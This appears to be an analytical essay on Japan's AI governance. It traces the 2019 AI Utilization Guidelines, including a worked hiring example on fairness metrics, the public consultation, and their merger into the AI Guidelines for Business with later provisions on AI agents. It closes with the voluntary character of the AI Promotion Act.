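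Demographic parity requires hiring the same share of men and women. The company could hire 35 of each, but only 20 women are qualified, so it would hire at least 15 unqualified women and turn away at least 15 qualified men.

Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro set out the standard definition of equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). For a yes-or-no prediction, both groups must have the same true positive rate (the share of qualified people whom the system selects) and the same false positive rate (the share of unqualified people whom it selects). In the hiring case:

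- P(selected | qualified, man) = P(selected | qualified, woman)
- P(selected | unqualified, man) = P(selected | unqualified, woman)

The annex first describes equalized odds similarly, as making the error rate independent of the sensitive attribute. But in a footnote on hiring, the Conference explains it as making the predicted distribution of hires between men and women match the actual one. This is a different and much weaker test because it compares only totals.

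| Selection | Men selected | Women selected | Demographic parity | Footnote's test | Standard equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 qualified, 0 unqualified | 20 qualified, 15 unqualified | Yes | No | No |
| B | 45 qualified, 5 unqualified | 10 qualified, 10 unqualified | No | Yes | No |
| C | 45 qualified, 5 unqualified | 18 qualified, 8 unqualified | No | No | Yes |

Selection B has the totals the footnote's test requires, 50 men and 20 women. But it includes 90% of the qualified men and only 50% of the qualified women, along with 10% of the unqualified men and 12.5% of the unqualified women. Selection C includes 90% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified candidates of each sex, yet it fails the test because it includes 26 women instead of 20.

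A company that relied on the footnote could therefore approve a system that overlooks half the qualified women. If the company's past hiring was discriminatory, a system could pass the footnote's test by repeating the old proportions. The standard test has a related weakness if a company treats its past decisions as proof of who was qualified. The Conference may have added the hiring case because a commenter had found the explanation of the criteria too difficult.

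The bankers' association asked how far a company should go in evening out the error rates, but the annex gives no figure. It suggests human intervention where the future is hard to predict statistically, where a decision needs a convincing reason, or where the data contain social bias against minorities. The bankers had commented earlier that human judgment is not always fair either, and asked whether the person who intervenes should have to show how they reached the decision.

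### Transparency and accountability

The Conference expects service providers and business users to keep logs of inputs and outputs, so that they can trace the cause of an accident or detect misuse. They should decide how often and how precisely to record, how long to keep the logs, how to protect them and how much to disclose. Systems that could endanger people may need more detailed logs and longer storage.

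Explanations matter most where a decision seriously affects someone's rights or interests. A company can use a model simple enough for people to interpret, or apply techniques that explain either a more opaque model as a whole or a single decision it makes. It can also vary the inputs slightly and observe the outputs. As in 2017, the Conference does not expect companies to disclose code or training data, and it asks them to consider privacy and trade secrets.

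Public bodies should go further because of the rule of law and due process. The annex suggests that they involve social minorities in designing an algorithm, explain the policy choices within it, and sign contracts that limit what a supplier may keep secret.

In the Guidelines, accountability means identifying who is responsible, giving the people affected a legitimate reason for a decision, and being able to compensate them where necessary. LINE, the messaging company, warned that readers would miss the part about compensation because it appeared only in a footnote. An individual commenter wanted that part deleted, arguing that liability comes from laws and contracts and that a guideline should not create it. It remains in a footnote in the final main text.

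If an AI system's decisions directly affect consumers or third parties, the company should publish a usage policy. The policy should state that the company uses AI, what it uses AI for and how, what the risks are, and whom to contact. The company should notify people if the effect on their rights or interests could be serious, and otherwise answer enquiries. It should also give notice when the system's behaviour changes or its use ends.

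The Conference does not necessarily expect a policy where AI is only an analytical aid, or where a person really makes the final decision. This exception could be wide. A bank might say that its loan officers decide, even if they almost always accept the system's recommendation. The word "really" (実質的に) should rule out such cases, but the bank judges whether the exception applies.

### Trade-offs

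The Conference acknowledges that the principles can conflict. Protecting privacy can make a system less accurate, because informative data become harder to obtain. Making the system explainable can reduce accuracy, raise costs and expose private or security-sensitive information. Removing bias may distort the data and reduce accuracy, and making the data representative may require collecting more personal information. Keeping more logs costs more and gives attackers more to steal.

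Companies should keep these conflicts in mind when they choose their measures, but the Conference offers no rule for resolving them. An individual commenter had asked for a method of weighing fairness against accuracy. Without such a rule, two banks could both follow the Guidelines and build very different systems, one that is easy to explain and another that is more accurate but opaque.

### Changes from the 2018 draft

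The ten headings stayed the same, but three changes affect whom the principles protect or address.

The Conference dropped the category of "indirect users", such as a doctor's patients or a bank's loan applicants, and counted them as third parties. In a draft of its 2019 report, it explained that it saw no need to set out separate points for them. They are still protected, but a loan applicant is now in the same category as a pedestrian hit by a self-driving taxi, even though the applicant has a relationship with the bank and could more easily ask for an explanation.

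In the 2018 draft, fairness meant avoiding unfair discrimination against individuals. The final principle also mentions bias and covers groups. The reference to groups was added late, after the Conference had already revised the draft following the consultation.

The accountability principle previously applied to service providers and business users, but now applies to all users. JEITA objected that the commentary was in fact about businesses and asked the Conference to say so. The principle still names all users, but the commentary says only that it is desirable for consumers to be accountable in proportion to their knowledge and ability.

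### The consultation and the freedom to choose

The Conference consulted the public from 15 June to 2 July 2019 and received 15 submissions, seven from organisations and eight from individuals. One individual sent 47 corrections, mostly of wording and style. Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, said that business could not support the report unless the Conference dealt with its objections.

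Keidanren objected to the word "guidelines". It argued that some documents with that name work as binding standards in practice, and feared that the title would discourage companies from using AI or raise their costs. It wanted to call the text a reference for drawing up guidelines, and added that if the Conference insisted on the title, one would have to doubt that it really meant the text to be non-binding. Fujitsu made a similar request but would have accepted a subtitle. The Conference kept the title, added the subtitle "a practical reference for the use of AI", and said in its published replies that nobody should apply the text word for word like a law.

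Keidanren's other main objection, which went the opposite way, was that a long list without priorities would suggest that every item was necessary. It asked the Conference to separate a minimum for all uses of AI from items that depended on the field. It also wanted fairness, accountability and transparency to be practically obligatory for certain uses, because a company that ignored bias could lose its reputation and face huge claims for damages. The Conference answered that its report already mentioned the international importance of these three principles, which hardly met the request for guidance on when a company must follow them.

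There are good reasons for letting companies choose. Fujitsu noted that AI ranges from self-driving cars to information retrieval, and a system that checks a production line for defects hardly needs a policy on discrimination. Trade-offs also make it difficult to set the same requirements for every system. Detailed logs may be vital in a car but an unnecessary privacy risk in a smart speaker.

But a company can also leave out the principle it would find most burdensome and still say it follows the Guidelines. It does not have to explain the omission, and nobody checks its choice. JEITA suggested that the Conference consider third-party certification, but the Guidelines do not provide for it.

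Another limit appears in the Conference's model case of a system that judges from images whether someone may commit a crime. The suggested measures include representative data, unbiased labels, respect for privacy and human intervention, but not asking whether anyone should build such a system. A company might raise that question under proper utilization or human dignity, but it does not have to.

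The case for flexibility is convincing for the choice of measures, but less so for the choice of principles. Keidanren's proposal would have preserved most of the freedom companies needed while giving the public a minimum to hold them to. The Conference could also have asked each company to publish its reasons for leaving out a principle, which would have taken little effort and created no legal duty.

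## From the Guidelines to the AI Guidelines for Business, 2019–2026

The Guidelines remained a separate text for less than five years. It is hard to establish what companies did with them in that time, because the best evidence of the Guidelines' use comes from other public bodies.

### Uptake

The clearest case is the AI Utilization Handbook, which Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency produced in 2020. The agency's working group explained its thinking in the *AI Working Group Report* (2020) of the Study Group on Consumers' Response to Digitalization. The group treated the Guidelines as explanatory notes for businesses writing their own AI principles, and reproduced some of the advice to consumers as an example. But it found that few existing government texts tied their precautions to specific things a consumer could do.

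The working group also surveyed consumers about AI products. Of nearly 37,000 people who answered a question about problems with AI, 53% worried about the security of their personal data and 43% about that data being used for other purposes. Many asked for plainer explanations, especially for the elderly. The Handbook therefore omits the detailed definition of AI. One part explains what AI can and cannot do, and the other gives checkpoints for particular products. The survey does not show how many people had heard of the Guidelines.

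The OECD lists the Guidelines in its database of national AI policies. The entry, *AI Utilisation Guidelines* (2022), has "No" in the field for evaluation. Its summary of the ten principles follows the wording of the 2018 draft, including the mention of "indirect users" that the Conference had dropped from the final text.

Neither source contains evidence that a company changed a system or gave up a use of AI because of the Guidelines. Some companies may well have done so, since a firm that borrowed a measure from the annex had no reason to report it, but it is impossible to tell how many without an evaluation.

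### Three documents and a new technology

In January 2022 the economy ministry issued version 1.1 of its own governance guidelines. These covered how a company should manage AI in a repeating cycle: analyse the risks, set goals, design a system to meet them, run it and evaluate the results. A firm that trained a model, sold it as a service and used it internally now had three voluntary texts to consult, two from MIC and one from the economy ministry.

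The ministries' second reason to revise was generative AI, which produces text, images or program code. In the introduction to the current text, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）* (2026), they name intellectual property infringement and the spread of false information as social risks that earlier AI had not posed.

Two events in May 2023 prompted the revision. The G7 summit in Hiroshima led to the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks on international rules for generative AI. In Tokyo, the AI Strategy Council, a government advisory body, published an issues paper. The council wanted to promote AI but also called for "guardrails" against its risks, according to *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について* by Iino (2024), an economy ministry official. In *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024), their overview of the result, MIC and the economy ministry explain that they started from the issues paper when merging the three texts.

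The two projects ran at the same time. In October 2023 the G7 issued eleven guiding principles for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. The principles include testing for risks before release, watching for misuse afterwards, publishing a system's limits and, where feasible, helping people recognise AI-generated content. In December the G7 extended the principles to everyone involved with such systems, as far as they apply, and added a twelfth on responsible use. The Japanese ministries published their draft the same month, consulted the public from 20 January to 19 February 2024, and issued version 1.0 of the AI Guidelines for Business on 19 April.

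The AI Guidelines for Business set out ten "common guidelines" for all AI systems and add the Hiroshima principles for the most advanced ones. The G7 later added a reporting scheme, and by March 2026, 25 organisations, nine of them Japanese companies, had published their answers on the OECD's website. The 2019 Guidelines never gave outsiders anything like these answers to read and compare.

Many of the same people were involved. Sudo's Conference and a group under Hirano worked on the text for MIC, alongside a separate group at the economy ministry. Together they produced the single document Maruyama had asked for in 2016.

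### What became of the ten principles

The new list also has ten headings, but only six come from the 2019 Guidelines. The table shows what became of each 2019 principle in version 1.2, which has the same ten headings as version 1.0.

| 2019 principle | Place in the common guidelines | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Proper utilization | A point under safety; human judgment also appears under fairness | Merged |
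| Data quality | A point under safety, as "proper learning" | Merged and renamed |
| Collaboration | Parts under innovation, accountability and security | Dropped as a heading |
| Safety | Safety | Kept; now also covers mental and environmental harm |
| Security | Security | Kept |
| Privacy | Privacy protection | Kept |
| Human dignity and individual autonomy | First point under "human-centric" | Merged |
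| Fairness | Fairness | Kept |
| Transparency | Transparency | Kept; now covers disclosure in general |
| Accountability | Accountability | Kept |

The other four headings are human-centric, education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation. All four have counterparts in the Social Principles of March 2019, which the ministries used as their foundation.

Some of the 2019 advice survived in detail. For example, the 2024 annex repeats the advice on minimum accuracy almost unchanged, though it now appears in the part for developers.

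Two ideas from the 2017 draft also returned: user assistance, under the human-centric heading, and controllability, under safety. On controllability, the ministries ask companies to ensure that humans can control a system, taking into account how serious and how likely a violation of rights would be. "Ensure" is the stronger verb used in the 2016 Takamatsu paper, and the provision does not mention supervision by other trusted AI.

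The AI Guidelines for Business are much firmer on manipulation than the 2019 Guidelines. The Conference had suggested warnings and education, but the ministries tell companies not to develop, provide or use AI that aims to improperly manipulate people's decisions or feelings, or that relies on influence people cannot consciously perceive.

The merger also partly addressed the objection that a company could quietly leave out an inconvenient principle. Under accountability, the ministries ask companies to report regularly to stakeholders on their progress with the common guidelines and any obstacles. Under the section on governance, companies are to analyse the risks and then decide whether to develop, provide or use a system at all, a question missing from the 2019 model case of a system for spotting possible criminals. Companies still judge their own answers, and the ministries let them take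 their limited resources into account.

The scope also grew. The Guidelines applied only to systems that could connect to a network, while the ministries say that the new text covers every conceivable AI system. The new definition still refers to learning and to the course of use, so JEITA's question about models that never change has no explicit answer. The worked examples suggest that such models are covered, since they include a hiring model trained on past applications, with no requirement that it keep learning after release.

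### Developers, providers and business users

The ministries sort businesses into three roles. An AI developer builds AI systems, an AI provider puts them into products or services for others, and an AI business user uses them in its own work. Public bodies count as businesses here, and one organisation can have several roles. In the loan-screening case, the company that builds the model and supplies it to the bank is both developer and provider, and the bank is a business user.

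The AI Guidelines for Business no longer address consumers. The ministries class them as "non-business users", together with people who do not use AI themselves but gain or lose from someone else's use of it. The loan applicant has therefore changed category for the second time and is now in the same one as the owner of a smart speaker. Data providers are also outside the scope, and the business that receives the data is responsible for how it handles the data.

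Leaving consumers out makes sense for a text about business conduct. The ministries refer consumers to a May 2024 Consumer Affairs Agency handbook on generative AI. They also ask business users to protect outsiders from unintended disadvantages. If a bank uses AI output to help assess a person, a human should make a reasonable judgment, and the bank should account for it and, within reason, offer a contact point for enquiries.

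### Later versions and AI agents

The ministries promised to keep revising the text, and the Conference still approves the updates, as its secretariat's slides *令和７年度の活動について* (2026) show. Version 1.01 followed in November 2024, version 1.1 on 28 March 2025 and version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. In *What Actually Changed in Version 1.2 of Japan's AI Business Operator Guidelines* (2026), Hamamoto, who writes for a company that sells AI services, counted 42 pages in the main text and 185 in the annex. The 2019 annex had about 50 pages. Members of the ministries' expert groups worried about small firms and local governments, so the ministries added a chatbot and a draft user's guide.

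Version 1.2 is the first to cover AI agents, which it defines as AI systems that perceive their environment and act autonomously to achieve a particular goal. The ministries' list of changes, *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026), describes the new risks: agents may take unintended actions, give attackers more ways in, become harder to control, or send internal data to outside systems.

The precautions depend on the role. Developers should limit the data an agent handles and bear in mind that a language model's explanation of a decision is a plausible account that does not reveal how the model reached it. Providers should restrict the agent's permissions and the tools it can connect to, and build in points where a person decides. Business users should regularly check the record of the agent's actions.

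These measures are more concrete than anything the Conference proposed in 2019 for networked AI. An agent with few permissions can do less damage, whether it fails on its own or because of another system.

The Conference's 2019 list of risks covers interactions between AI systems more specifically than the AI Guidelines for Business do, and includes, for example, a failure that spreads through a whole network. Such problems would arise in what the ministries call "agentic AI", systems in which several agents make decisions and act towards a goal. The ministries gave the term a footnote, remarked that agentic AI may amplify risks, and left the rest for later years. In the main text, however, they do ask companies to explain the risks of linking their AI systems to others over the internet.

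Hamamoto found the silence frustrating because chains of agents acting on each other's output already cause difficulties in practice. He still thought the ministries were right to wait, since an official definition written too early can be hard to undo. That is a fair reason to delay a definition, but the ministries could have listed the risks without one, much as the Conference did in 2019.

Four months later, *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) came closer to the earlier warning by linking agentic AI to "large-scale failures caused by chains of malfunctions", unclear responsibility and autonomous cyberattacks.

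### What is binding, and on whom

Japan's AI Promotion Act became law on 4 June 2025 and took full effect on 1 September. Most of it concerns the state. The government must draw up a basic plan and a guideline on appropriate research and use, study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and give guidance and advice based on what it finds. The prime minister chairs a headquarters that includes all the other ministers.

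Article 7 of the *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025) is the main provision for companies. In the English version, businesses are to "endeavor" to use AI actively and "must cooperate" with government measures. Citizens need only endeavor to learn about AI and to cooperate. The Act contains no penalties.

| Text | Addressed to | Force |
|---|---|---|
| AI Promotion Act, June 2025 | State, local governments, research institutions, businesses, citizens | Law; businesses must cooperate with government measures, without penalties |
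| Guideline under Article 13, 19 December 2025 | The same groups | Voluntary |
| Second basic plan, 14 July 2026 | Mainly ministries and agencies | Government policy; creates no duties for companies |
| AI Guidelines for Business 1.2, 31 March 2026 | Developers, providers, business users | Voluntary |

The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025) includes consumers again, this time as citizens, twenty months after the ministries left them out. The government has to rely on persuasion to spread the guideline. In March 2026, for example, officials sent the guideline to the Japan Hospital Association and asked it to inform its members.

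Ordinary law still applies to AI. Companies must follow the rules on personal information, intellectual property and their own industry. If an AI product damages someone's property, the owner may have a claim under product liability law or the Civil Code. But neither the AI Promotion Act nor the voluntary texts give a loan applicant the right to an explanation when a bank's model rejects her application.

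### The dispute over the voluntary approach

In version 1.2, the ministries defend soft law on the grounds that Japan needs AI because its workforce is shrinking, that legislation lags behind the technology, and that detailed legal duties could hold back innovation. They add that a company may lose business if society finds its precautions inadequate.

The record only partly supports the argument about speed. The ministries issued four versions in under two years and could add AI agents without a bill in parliament. But version 1.1, of March 2025, did not mention agents, and agentic AI still lacks proper treatment, so soft law can lag too. The argument from lost business also depends on customers being able to see what a company does, and a rejected applicant usually cannot tell whether the bank tested its model for bias.

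Lawyers disagree more about how much the law matters than about what it says. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a guide for businesses, describes the obligations on private companies as limited. In a newsletter on Japan's AI legislation, One Asia Lawyers Group (2026) accepts that Article 7 is in substance the only provision aimed at companies, but says it is a mistake to conclude that companies don't need to do anything. In its view, the Article 13 guideline and the AI Guidelines for Business fill the gaps in the Act and set the standard of conduct in practice.

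That may be true of firms with demanding customers or a reputation to protect. The state can add some pressure as a buyer, and the Digital Agency took the AI Guidelines for Business into account in its 2025 rules for government purchases of generative AI. A firm that sells to neither demanding customers nor the state has much less reason to follow the guidelines.

In comments on the draft second plan (2026), the Japan Association of New Economy, an industry body, complained that the government had allowed less than a week for responses, and asked for about a month. It had made a similar complaint about the Article 13 guideline, for which the Cabinet Office's call for comments (2025) allowed seven days, from 5 to 11 December. The Conference had allowed 18 days for comments in 2019, and the two ministries had allowed 31 days in 2024.

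The association conceded that the law did not require a consultation on the plan. Its complaint is still serious, because voluntary rules depend on companies' willingness to accept them, and companies have less reason to accept a text they had no real chance to discuss. This does not mean that Japan needs stricter rules, and the association did not ask for any in this complaint.

The government no longer treats the present arrangement as settled. In the second plan, the Cabinet Office promises to keep reviewing the system, including the Act, because the risks have become more complex and serious. The review could tighten or loosen regulation. Jiji Press, in *Japan to Launch AI-Linked Reform Promotion Council* (2026), reported that a new council would overhaul the legal framework for AI, but that the government's main concern was spreading the use of AI as the population declines. The Liberal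 Democratic Party's digital policy group, in *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), likewise wants to move the debate from how strict regulation should be to how to design trust.

To help people harmed by AI, the plan promises more public advice services and measures to help companies set up their own complaint procedures. A rejected loan applicant would then have somewhere to take her questions, but the bank could still decide how much to tell her.
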